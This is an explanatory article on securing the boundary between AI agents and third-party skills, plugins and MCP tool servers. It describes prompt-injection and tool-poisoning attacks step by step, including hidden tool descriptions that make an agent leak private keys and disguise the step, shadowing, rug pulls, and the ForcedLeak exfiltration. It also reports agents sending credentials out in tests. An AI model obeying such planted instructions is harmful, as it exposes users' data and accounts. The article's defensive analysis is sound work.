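# Who defends the boundary between AI agents and third-party skills and tools

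## What are agent skills, plugins and tool servers?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as searching a company's files, sending email or changing code, and chooses its own steps until it has finished. Much of what an agent can do comes from add-ons that neither the model's maker nor the user wrote. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task. A tool server is a program that offers the agent functions to call, such as a search of a customer database. A plugin packs several of these into one installation. Users find these add-ons in public catalogues, called registries or marketplaces, and the agent then acts on their contents with the user's access to files and accounts.

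The boundary between the agent and this outside material lies where third-party skills, plugins, tool descriptions and tool results enter the text the model reads, and where the model sends out its requests for action.

### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a model that directs its own process and use of tools, whereas older software followed a fixed script. An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts its plan, repeating these steps until it completes the task or needs a person's input, while a chatbot stops after answering.

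Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness contains the instructions and guardrails the model works under, such as a rule never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is the product and machine the agent runs on, which determine what files, websites and systems it can reach. Engineers often use "harness" more broadly, for all the software around the model that assembles what it reads, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. The broader sense is more useful for security because the model interacts with the outside world only through this software.

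The model's context is everything it reads at a given step. The harness rebuilds the context for each step from the standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. An outsider whose words get into the context can therefore affect what the agent does next.

### Tool calls and MCP

Andrea Chiarelli describes a single tool call in *What AI Tools, MCP Servers, and Skills Actually Do*, a guide from Auth0, which sells login software. The developer first writes a tool definition with a name (`get_customer_record`), a plain-English description and a schema that formally lists the inputs the tool expects. The model reads the definition along with the user's request to look up customer C-12345, then produces a tool call, a short structured block containing the tool's name and the customer number. The harness runs the function and adds the tool result to the context, and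 the model continues from there. Chiarelli advises developers that the description matters more than the schema. The model relies on the description to decide whether to call the tool at all, so whoever writes it has some influence over when the agent acts.

Developers used to rewrite these definitions for every application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, lets one tool server work with any agent that supports the protocol. According to MCP's *Architecture overview*, the AI application acts as the host and creates a separate client, a small connector, for each server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools with their names, descriptions and schemas. The host combines the lists from all its servers into one set for the model to choose from. When the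 model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the host passes the result back to the model as part of the conversation.

A local server, such as the standard file-system server, runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages directly with the host. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, communicates over the web and usually serves many clients at once. The two carry different risks because a local server is a program on the user's computer, while a remote server receives only the data sent in calls and access to any accounts the user has connected to it. However, the operator of a remote server can change how it behaves without anyone on the user's side installing anything.

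The current version of the Model Context Protocol specification is dated July 28, 2026, and its maintainers aim to publish the next on March 30, 2027. The July version made the protocol stateless, which means each request carries all the information the server needs. It also put the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a checkpoint between agent and server can allow or block the call without opening the message body. According to the release notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Download counts normally include automated builds, so they are a better measure of the protocol's spread among programs than of how many people use it.

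Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, requires clients to treat a server's annotations (optional notes on how a tool behaves) as untrusted unless they trust the server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge in their overview that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, which leaves enforcement to application developers.

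### Skills

Anthropic also devised the skill format, and published it as an open standard on December 18, 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. Instructions in ordinary prose follow, with no restriction on what they contain. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. In Chiarelli's example, a skill for customer refunds has the agent verify the account, look up the purchase, refund anything under $500 and less than 30 days old, and hand the rest to a person. The definitions of the tools the skill uses include none of these steps or limits.

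Agents load a skill in three stages, which Agent Skills names discovery, activation and execution:

- At discovery, when a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- Activation comes when a task matches a description. The agent then reads the whole of SKILL.md into the context, ideally fewer than 5,000 tokens.
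- During execution the agent follows the instructions, opening further files or running scripts as the task requires.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) shows how an agent loads a skill, using one for PDF documents as the example. The names and descriptions of the installed skills go into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The model then runs an ordinary command to read SKILL.md, and opens a second file on form-filling only when the user wants a form filled in. The skill also contains a Python script that extracts the fields from a form. The agent can run it without loading the script or the PDF into the context, which saves space but also means that an agent can run an outsider's code that the model has never read.

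Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, put the idea formally. They write a skill as

s = (A, I, C, T, π, E)

where A is the condition that activates it, I the instructions, C the constraints on where it applies, T the tools it can use, π the policy that orders the steps, and E the intended effects. They add a permission rule: a skill may activate only if T is a subset of the tools that the agent's current situation permits, and they count any breach as privilege escalation. The rule describes how a secure system ought to behave. The open format has nothing as strong. Its nearest equivalent, an optional field listing tools that are pre-approved for the skill, is still experimental, and support for it varies between products.

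### Plugins and registries

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a typical plugin system. A plugin is a folder that can combine skills, tool servers, definitions of helper agents, and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as after every edit, without any decision by the model. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* warns that an enabled plugin is part of every session, even if the user never calls on it, because the names and descriptions of its skills normally stay in the context on every turn and its tool servers run alongside. Anything the plugin runs has the user's privileges.

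A marketplace in Claude Code is just a file that lists plugins and where to fetch them. Claude Code adds Anthropic's official marketplace by default, and users can add others, including ones published by colleagues or strangers.

Skills have their own registries. The web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh, where a single command installs a skill. The site ranks skills by number of installations (*About skills.sh*). Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* lists more than a dozen agents that the command had already worked with at launch, including Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so one published skill can reach users of many competing products. On February 20, 2026, Vercel's chief of software put the total at more than 69,000 skills and 2 million installations (Qu, 2026, *Skills Night*). ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw, held 5,705 skills on February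 7, according to the community catalogue *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* (2026). The catalogue's compilers set aside 1,177 of those as possible spam and 492 as duplicates or near-duplicates, so raw totals can overstate how many distinct, genuine skills a registry holds. Both counts are ten months old, and the registries are probably much larger now.

### One expense claim, step by step

Anthropic illustrates an agent at work with a request to submit the receipts from a business trip. Suppose nobody involved means any harm, and the employee making the request has installed an expenses skill from a public registry and connected two remote tool servers, one for the expense system and one for the company's shared drive.

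| Step | Outsider's text that enters the context | Action that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Names and descriptions of installed skills; tool definitions from both servers | None by the model |
| The employee asks the agent to file the receipts | None | None |
| The agent opens the expenses skill | The body of SKILL.md | A command to read a file |
| The agent reads the photographed receipts | Whatever the hotel and restaurants printed on them | A command to read the images |
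| The agent runs the skill's script to convert currencies | The script's output | A command that runs the skill author's code |
| The agent submits the hotel charge | The expense server's reply: the charge exceeds the nightly cap | A tool call carrying the amount, date and vendor |
| The agent asks whether it may look up the policy, and the employee agrees | The drive server's reply, with the policy and anything else in that file | A tool call to the shared drive |
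| The agent resubmits the charge with the explanation the policy demands | The expense server's confirmation | A second tool call to the expense system |

By the end, the model has received text from the skill's author, the operators of two servers and a hotel. The employee has typed one request and approved one step. Some of the text in the table, such as the policy, comes from inside the company, but the model receives it through the same channel as the rest, and anyone who can edit the file on the shared drive can add to it.

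### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model does what the attacker wants. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches a user's inbox, where one email contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. In the expense claim, the same instruction could be in small print on the hotel's invoice.

The attack works because a language model receives the system prompt, the user's request, the skill and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, from which it computes what should come next. The harness labels each part with its origin, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than words found in a document. But the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and a cleverly worded passage can sometimes override the learned weighting. Language models lack the separation available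 in databases, where a programmer can send a command and a customer's input separately, and the database will then never run the input as a command.

Skills make this problem worse because they consist of instructions. A filter could remove every instruction to the agent from an invoice with little harm, since an invoice shouldn't contain any. Software that inspects a skill has to judge whether its instructions serve the user, which is much harder than detecting them.

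### What a log can show

Tool calls and skills also differ in the evidence they leave. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports on a white paper by Noma Security, which sells protection for agents. When an agent calls a tool over MCP, defenders can record the parameters and the response, and match both to a known action. With a skill, they can record that it loaded, but its effect then happens within the model's reasoning. They may later find a deleted file or a sent email, but they can only guess whether a particular sentence in the skill caused it. Badhe and colleagues also find that people can verify a tool in advance from its schema, but can only partly verify a skill.

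The contrast is sound, though less clear-cut than Noma suggests. Tool descriptions and results also influence the model through its reasoning, and a misleading sentence in a tool description is as hard to connect to a later action as one in a skill. The log of a call to a remote server shows what the agent sent but not what the operator did with it. Skills do leave some trace. In Anthropic's example, the agent opens SKILL.md with a command that the harness can record, and any action the skill prompts must also pass through the harness. However, the log doesn't show whether reading the skill led to the action.

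Skills are easier to monitor than tool servers in one respect. They are usually static files that change only when someone updates them, so a reviewer can read the same text the agent will read. If the user's settings call for the latest version of a tool server, the agent may fetch a different program each time it loads the server.

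## Why is this boundary called the new perimeter?

### From the firewall to the login

In computer security, a perimeter is the line between a company's network and everything outside it. From the 1990s, companies guarded that line with a firewall, a device that inspects traffic and blocks whatever the company's rules forbid. In *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, Spencer and Pizio (2023) attribute the firewall's success partly to convenience. Large companies had too many machines to secure one by one, so they concentrated on guarding the edge and treated everything behind it as roughly equally trustworthy. Bill Cheswick, who set up an early gateway for AT&T, described the result in 1990 as a crunchy shell around a "soft, chewy centre".

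In 2003 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum to argue that the boundary around a company's network no longer protected it. Partner firms needed access to internal systems, staff worked on other companies' premises, and one founder recalled that AstraZeneca's firewall had 2,500 undocumented rules. The forum's ideas influenced zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, the US standards agency, tells companies to assume that an attacker is already inside the network and to check every request for access, wherever it comes from.

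As security came to depend less on location and more on the login, "identity is the new perimeter" became a slogan. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, used a version of it in *Identity as a new security perimeter* (2023). Prakash Mana of Cloudbrink, which sells remote-access networking, repeats it in *The New Perimeter Is the User* and mentions AI agents among the reasons. Kenneth Hartman, who teaches cloud security for the training company SANS, objects in *Rethinking "Identity Is the New Perimeter"* that identities cross perimeters, while the perimeter is the place where someone checks them. He prefers to speak of trust boundaries, the points where assumptions about identity, integrity or confidentiality change.

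### Four premises

People who extend this history to agents start from four premises. Outsiders write text that enters the model's context, and the model can't reliably separate that text from the user's instructions. The agent acts with the user's access. Companies' existing controls inspect code, networks and logins, but not the meaning of text.

Researchers had published most of this by 2023. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) tested systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat and showed that a model retrieving text can be like a user running a stranger's program, because the text can steer the model. They described language models as vulnerable gatekeepers to the systems behind them. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 plugins for ChatGPT, an early kind of third-party tool. Each plugin had one description for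 the user and another for the model, so a developer could write text for the model that the user had no reason to read. Iqbal and colleagues argued that nobody should trust a plugin implicitly, since anyone could write one.

People with no product to sell support the claim that models can't separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that developers may never fix prompt injection completely because a model reads everything as one run of tokens. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. The comparison also shows why the user's access matters. Designers should expect the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools.

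The claim about existing controls comes mostly from vendors, and it is the weakest of the four. CrowdStrike, which sells the Falcon security platform, says in *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) that code sets the security boundary in ordinary software, while for agents "the security boundary is written in natural language". Its example is a tool that adds two numbers, but whose description tells the agent to read the user's private login key first and pass it along as a "sidenote". Software that analyses code finds nothing wrong, because the tool's code is harmless.

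The example proves less than CrowdStrike suggests. A plain search of the description for the key file's location would find the attack, and companies have long used software that judges text, such as spam filters. But they lack a dependable way to judge text that an attacker can reword. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases for that reason.

F5, which sells products that manage and protect application traffic, starts from similar facts but proposes a different remedy. In F5's *Agent skills* (2026), Lori MacVittie, a senior engineer there, argues that a skill only declares what an agent intends to do and enforces nothing, and that the tool layer is the one enforceable boundary because every meaningful action crosses it. She would put a "tool firewall" there, a checkpoint outside the model that inspects each call, holds the long-lived credentials and issues short-lived ones when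 policy allows. CrowdStrike instead asks for controls on the agent's reasoning, including a record of which tools it considered and why, though it also recommends ordinary measures such as pinning versions and checking parameters.

The advantage of MacVittie's checkpoint is that it doesn't need to judge what a sentence means, which it can do no better than a network firewall. Her argument therefore depends on the agent's access, and very little on the gap in existing controls that CrowdStrike describes.

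### Two conclusions

Advocates draw two conclusions from these premises and often treat them as one. The empirical conclusion is that most attacks on agents come through this boundary, and the engineering conclusion is that controls belong here. Either could be true without the other. Attackers might favour malicious skills, but a rule on where data may leave the machine might be the easiest way to stop them. Or most losses might come from stolen passwords, but a checkpoint on tool calls would still limit what a thief could make the agent do.

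The strength of the empirical claim depends on how broadly the boundary is defined. If it includes every tool result, such as emails and web pages, almost any outsider's prompt injection crosses it, and the claim is true nearly by definition. The claim is substantial only if the boundary is limited to skills, plugins and tool servers that attackers wrote or took over. Testing that version would require tracing a broad set of incidents to their points of entry, including incidents that began with stolen credentials, ordinary software flaws or hostile users. Counts of bad skills can't test it. *AgentTrap* (2026) cites an audit that found a critical risk in more than half of 13,728 public skills, but those risks include weaknesses, such as a missing approval step, that are not attacks.

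A useful test of the engineering claim would run the same attacks against controls in different places, use attackers who know the defence, and record how much work the agent still gets done. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Their filter on tool results stopped every attack in one standard benchmark, but a tougher staged attack got past it 30% of the time on one set of tasks. They assumed that the tools were not malicious and only passed on poisoned data, so the result is weak evidence about malicious tool servers.

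They also found that a benchmark's design can make attacks look more dangerous than they are. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from more than 70% to about 9%.

### Rival places for the controls

Neither CrowdStrike's article nor F5's uses the word "perimeter". Others in the industry do, but they put it in different places. The Jericho Forum's members were customers with large budgets who told vendors what to build. Now vendors do most of the naming, and each tends to place the perimeter close to its own product. That is a reason to check their arguments, but not to dismiss them.

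In *Network-Layer, Not Everywhere-Layer*, Portnox, which sells network access control, argues that the perimeter belongs at the network, its oldest location. Portnox says that every agent, whoever built it, must cross the network to do anything that matters, and that an agent that can't reach an outside server can't send it stolen data. The author, a product marketing manager, accepts that other layers have a role but argues that companies with controls everywhere end up with nobody in charge of them.

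A 2025 case shows the weakness of network rules that limit where an agent can send data. Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in a web form that companies using Salesforce provide for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer data to an outside address. The address was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. Network rules also don't help when a skill's script damages files on the user's own machine.

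Identity has the advantage that companies already know how to manage it. In TechRadar's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, Vinay Patel, security chief of the customer-service software company Zendesk, recommends that an agent's access expire or be reviewed periodically. He also wants audit records to name both the person who authorised an action and the agent that carried it out. These measures catch abandoned agents and make someone accountable, but they don't stop a legitimate agent with valid credentials from following an outsider's instructions.

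David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. In the expense claim, an agent that had just read the hotel's receipt would lose access to the shared drive, but also to the expense system, so designers would have to split the job between one model that reads and another that acts. The rule suits skills even less well, because an agent with only the skill author's privileges couldn't open the user's files to do the work the user installed the skill for.

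An article from O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and training, argues that controls should check an agent's actions, because "the injection isn't the breach; the action is". Checking whether a payment exceeds a limit gives a definite answer, unlike judging whether a passage hides a malicious instruction. In the article's example, ordinary code outside the model checks each invoice that an agent wants to approve. The code refuses anything over $50,000, accepts only registered vendors and calls in a person for amounts above $10,000. It would refuse a $1.2 million payment even if an attacker had fooled the model.

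The same rules would let through a fraudulent $9,000 invoice from a registered vendor. The article concedes that the method works only for actions with a fixed structure, and that some judgements, such as whether an email is phishing, have none. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a series of tool calls can be unsafe even if each call looks harmless.

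F5's tool firewall is a version of control at the action, and it has drawn objections of its own:

- *SkillGuard* (2026) points out that a policy on tools may block one unsafe action but leave in the context the text that prompted it, where it can steer later steps.
- Geordie AI, which sells oversight of agents, notes in *Skills, Plugins, and Shell Commands* that much of what agents use lies outside MCP. A gateway that watches only MCP traffic would miss a skill's script.
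- Peter Vincent, technology chief of the agent-security company Outerlimit, objects that gateways control the use of a secret after the agent already has it. Vincent compares this to giving someone your card details and then insisting on approving each purchase. He would decide first what the agent may hold at all.

F5's design partly addresses Vincent's point because its agents never hold direct credentials to outside systems, but it doesn't cover sensitive documents that an agent has to read to do its job. Some attacks also do harm without a tool call. Greshake and colleagues describe models that give the user a false summary on an attacker's instructions, which a checkpoint on actions would not catch.

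David Mytton is chief executive of Arcjet, which sells security tools that developers build into their applications. In SC Media's *AI agents have broken the security perimeter*, he argues for control across the whole workflow. A support agent may read a ticket, search internal documents, pull a customer's record and issue a refund. A gateway can log each step, but whether the refund is right depends on a business rule, and the information that led to the refund may have entered several steps earlier. *Intent is the new epicenter of agentic security*, from Forrester, which sells research and advice, makes a related case for examining the path an agent takes towards its objective, since an agent can complete its task while breaking policy throughout.

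This proposal comes closest to answering a security team's question. It is also the hardest to build, because someone must write down the business rules, and judging intent often requires another model, which an attacker could also fool. Mytton concludes that the perimeter is at every place an agent can make a decision. Portnox's article has a fair reply to such definitions: "The perimeter isn't everywhere. That's what makes it a perimeter."

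Others think existing security principles are enough for agents, without a new boundary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the best technical case for this view. An operating system treats its users as untrusted and checks each request before allowing access to a file or device, and the paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted user too. But it also explains that this is hard to do today because many OpenClaw-type agents run the model, tools, memory and file access in one trust zone, and a security policy may be only a sentence in the prompt.

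Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells protection for agents, disputes a commercial version of the same view. In *Your Existing Security Stack Wasn't Built for Agents*, he writes that Anthropic told security chiefs in a webinar to extend the tools they already had. He replies that his customers are holding back on agents because those tools can't secure them. People who seek out an agent-security company are likely to say this, and Anthropic gains when companies deploy agents quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes a middle position, saying that existing controls can handle some threats but others need expanded or entirely new ones.

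### An inside full of strangers

The word "perimeter" fits agents badly because it presupposes a trusted inside, and an agent's context, as in the expense claim, mixes the user's words with those of several outsiders. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier write in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries". An agent has to read outsiders' text to be useful, so its designers deliberately let in text that an attacker may have written. Injected text can also outlast the step that brought it in, for instance when the harness condenses a long conversation and the summary keeps the injected instruction.

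An effective perimeter would have to leave the model outside. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output other software must check before anything runs. The perimeter then protects the files, credentials and systems that the agent can reach. Spencer and Pizio note that builders used the word "firewall" long before network engineers did, for a wall that stopped a kitchen fire from spreading through the house, whereas a network firewall keeps danger out. A tool firewall is closer to the builders' kind because it limits the damage after an attacker's text has reached the model.

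Jing and colleagues count five boundaries to defend: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and the whole system and its environment. A failure at one can spread to the others. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) identifies several boundaries in the life of a single skill, from its admission to a registry, through the agent's choice to load it, to its later updates.

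Pomerium, which sells an access gateway, argues in *Agents Have Boundary Issues. Your Infrastructure Shouldn't* (2026) that the five-boundary survey proves enforcement has to sit outside the model. The survey does treat explicit limits on tools as more reliable than the model's own reading of instructions, but it also includes defences that harden the model. In *GreyZone* (2026), an attack's success depends on both how the agent interprets the content and what its environment then allows it to do.

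## How does an attack cross the boundary?

An attack on an agent begins with something an outsider can write and ends with an action the user didn't want. It has to get past any existing protection, such as a code review, an approval prompt or a list of permitted destinations. Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker controls.

| What the attacker controls | Protection the attack avoids | Part of the agent that fails |
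|---|---|---|
| A skill's instructions or scripts | Antivirus checks; the caution a user would show towards a stranger | The model, or the harness that runs the script |
| A tool's description | Review of the tool's code; the approval prompt | The model, and the harness's display |
| Content that an honest tool returns | Vetting of the tool; logins | The model, then the limits on where data can go |
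| A component that someone has already approved | Review at installation | The harness, which keeps relying on the old approval |
| Text that reaches a flaw in an honest skill | Searches for malicious skills | The harness's command line, or the skill's own code |
| Files in a project folder | The prompt asking whether to trust the folder | The harness, which acts on the files too early or trusts them too broadly |

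### Hostile skills

An attacker who publishes a skill first needs agents to choose it. Agents pick skills by their names and descriptions, so attackers can fill a description with popular search terms, invent ratings and certifications, or publish many near-copies in the hope that one is chosen. *Agent Skill Security* treats these tricks as separate attacks because they succeed before the agent reads the skill's instructions.

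A skill's SKILL.md file can include, among ordinary steps, one that serves the attacker, such as uploading a credentials file as part of "setup". Once the agent opens the skill, the model reads all the steps as one procedure and sends the commands to the harness, which runs them under the user's account. Antivirus software looks for harmful programs, so it misses instructions written in prose. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of confirmed malicious skills, which found 84.2% of the malicious behaviour in SKILL.md rather than in code.

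The model may not notice a harmful step in a skill. In a test that Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that read like routine task instructions, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. One step asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences compare an action with what the user wants, and in this case the request came from the user. The test didn't involve a skill, so it gives no success rate for skills. But the same comparison is less useful for skills too, because the user has chosen the skill and the agent reads it as guidance for the user's task.

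A hostile script doesn't need to fool the model, because the model may run it without reading it. The attack then depends on how much the harness lets the script access.

### Tool descriptions that steer the model

CrowdStrike's tool that adds two numbers closely follows an example that Invariant Labs, which builds security tools for agents, published on April 1, 2025. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) was the first public demonstration of tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description.

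The researchers connected their own server to Cursor, a coding agent. Cursor put the full description of the server's tool into the model's context but showed the user only a short summary. In the hidden part, the researchers told the model that the tool would fail unless it received the contents of the user's private login key file and a settings file that typically holds credentials for other tool servers. They also told the model to cover this step with an explanation of arithmetic. When the user asked for a sum, the model read both files and put their contents in a spare input field of the tool call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid the full input even in the expanded view. The user approved what looked like an addition, and the files' contents went to the server.

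The approval prompt appeared, but the harness showed the user less than it had shown the model. A better dialog would fix only part of this problem. Invariant Labs points out that a model can also encode stolen data, so the user would see a meaningless string.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected two servers to Cursor, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that added numbers. In the adding tool's description, they claimed that it had a side effect on the email tool, so all messages now had to go to a different address. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the researchers' address instead.

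In one example of what Invariant Labs calls shadowing, a malicious tool's description makes the agent send email to the wrong address through a trusted server. The agent never has to call the malicious tool, so a record of tool calls lists only calls to the trusted server, and the wrong address is the one sign of trouble. This is possible because the host combines every server's descriptions into one context, where any of them can affect how the model uses the others. A company that approves servers one at a time would miss the attack.

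Invariant Labs published screenshots of successful runs but no success rates, so its experiments show that the attack was possible in one product in early 2025, but not how often it would work against current models.

### Hostile content from an honest tool

Even a thorough review of a tool server cannot establish what the server will fetch. In Anthropic's example, a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub passes malware checks and then loads a README (a software project's introductory document) written by an attacker. If the README leads the agent to send data out, an investigator will find little afterwards, because the log records a successful, authorised call.

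Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took 500 READMEs from public projects and inserted a step that looked like normal setup but sent local files to an outside server. Agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models carried out the step in about 84% of tests when the researchers phrased it as a direct command, and in about 91% when they placed it in a document two links away from the README. Fifteen people each reviewed three documents, and none identified the malicious step. The group was small, but the result suggests that asking users to read documentation first is a weak safeguard.

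### ForcedLeak, from web form to stolen records

ForcedLeak, a 2025 Salesforce flaw, shows the whole route of an attack, from an outsider's text to data leaving the company. Noma Security named the flaw, which received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum repost of Noma's account, gives the steps in detail.

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents that work on a company's customer records. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead, a public form where people such as conference visitors can leave contact details. The form saves each entry as a sales lead among the company's records, so an attacker can add text to those records without an account.

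1. Noma's researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", which told them that the agent would respond to requests unrelated to sales.
2. They looked for a place to put their instructions. The form's name, company and email fields held 40 to 80 characters each, but the description field held 42,000.
3. In that field they wrote a numbered list of requests. Some were harmless, one asked for the email addresses of the company's other leads, and the last asked the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained the answers.
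4. An employee later gave the agent a routine instruction to check the new lead, respond to the questions in it and draft an email. The researchers wrote this request themselves, as an example of what staff would normally type.
5. The agent read the lead, treated the list as part of its task and looked up the other leads with the access it had been built to use.
6. The agent's reply included the image. Loading an image means requesting it from a web address, so the request delivered the customers' email addresses to the researchers' server.

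Salesforce's content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a page may load material, should have blocked the last step. But the list still included the lapsed domain that the researchers had bought, so their server counted as trusted. Noma says the data could not have left without the trusted domain.

The attack depended on two failures. The model couldn't tell a customer's text from an employee's instruction, and the rule on destinations allowed a domain name without any check on who owned it. A checkpoint on tool calls might not have flagged the attack either, because the agent's only call was an ordinary search of sales leads and the data left when the image loaded.

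Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and published it on September 25. By then, according to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun to block its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. In August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had announced that a person would have to confirm some agent actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. That change reduces the harm from other injections, but it wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, which used none of those actions. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the case as a demonstration of what an attacker could have done, and Noma reported no theft from a real company.

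Itay Ravia, head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on a Microsoft product that Aim had disclosed earlier. Ravia expected more such attacks, and another soon followed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) reports that Capsule Security used public forms to get data out of Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The Agentforce agent emailed the records out, according to Claw Times. Salesforce's rule about web addresses did not stop the agent from sending email. Salesforce said it had fixed the scenario and now requires a person to confirm by default before an agent sends email.

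Data can also leak through a trusted destination that its rightful owner still controls. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs in an isolated environment that allows traffic to Anthropic's servers, because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to Anthropic under the attacker's account. The network check allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks whose account each request uses, and concludes that approving a domain means approving everything a program can do there.

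### Components that change after approval

People usually approve a component once and then use it for months. Invariant Labs uses the term "rug pull" for a server that replaces a harmless tool description after the user has approved it. The client later loads the new description into the context, and nobody learns of the change unless the harness compares the new text with the old. An attacker who combines a rug pull with shadowing can take control of an agent through a tool that looked safe on approval and that the agent never calls.

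An attack can arrive in an update to a skill. *Agent Skill Security* describes updates that ask for more permissions, add hostile instructions while leaving the description unchanged, or replace a harmless tool with a more powerful one. An attacker may also take over the publisher's account and send the update from there. Digital signatures alone don't stop a rollback attack, in which someone replaces a repaired skill with an older version that has a known hole. The old version's signature is still valid, because a signature proves who made a file but not that it is safe to use now.

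Invariant Labs recommends pinning, with a check that the description still matches the approved one. This works well for a skill or a local server, because the files are on the user's machine. It works only partly for a remote server, because the operator can start keeping copies of everything the agent sends without changing the description, and the agent cannot detect this. Anthropic says it continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory, and it advises users to treat any others as untrusted and try them on fake data first.

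### Code flaws in honest skills and servers

A well-meaning author can still write a skill with code that an attacker can exploit. Li and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026, of which 44.3% contained code. They assumed that the author and user were honest and that the attacker could write only content the agent would later read, such as an email or a web page.

The researchers borrowed their method from taint analysis, a way of following untrusted data through a program. It uses three sets, written

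τ = (S, K, N)

where S holds the sources at which outside data enters, K the sinks, meaning operations that are dangerous if an attacker controls their input, and N the checks that make data safe. A program has a flaw if data can travel from a source in S to a sink in K without passing a check in N. For a skill, the sources are the inputs that the agent supplies when it runs a script. The sinks are operations that pass text to the operating system as a command or run it as program code.

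One travel-booking skill has a script that takes a city name from the agent and pastes it into a system command. If the agent copied the "city" from an email, the sender could put a command in that field, and the script would run it with the user's access. However, the skill's documented commands bypass this script, so an agent may never use it.

To find the flaws, Li and colleagues ran a text search for skills that contained a dangerous operation, then used software to trace the data flows in those skills' Python and JavaScript code. After they filtered out patterns known to be harmless, 848 skills remained. One researcher reviewed all of them by hand and confirmed that 315, or about 0.6% of the registry, had an exploitable path from the agent's input to command or code execution. A second reviewer labelled the same skills independently and agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ, a measure of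 agreement beyond chance, was 0.645). They disagreed mostly about whether the agent or the person running it sets certain values. The count is probably low, because the main scan didn't cover shell scripts, and a later extension to two more JavaScript file types added 32 skills.

Ordinary software scanners focus on dependencies, the outside code libraries a program uses. The researchers could identify exact library versions for 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of those used a version with a publicly known flaw. In most cases the flaw was already public when the author published the skill. An agent's input could reach the faulty function in only 47 of the 1,555, because libraries are large and a skill uses a small part of each. Many of the known flaws also matter less for skills because they let a stranger crash a server, and skills usually aren't servers.

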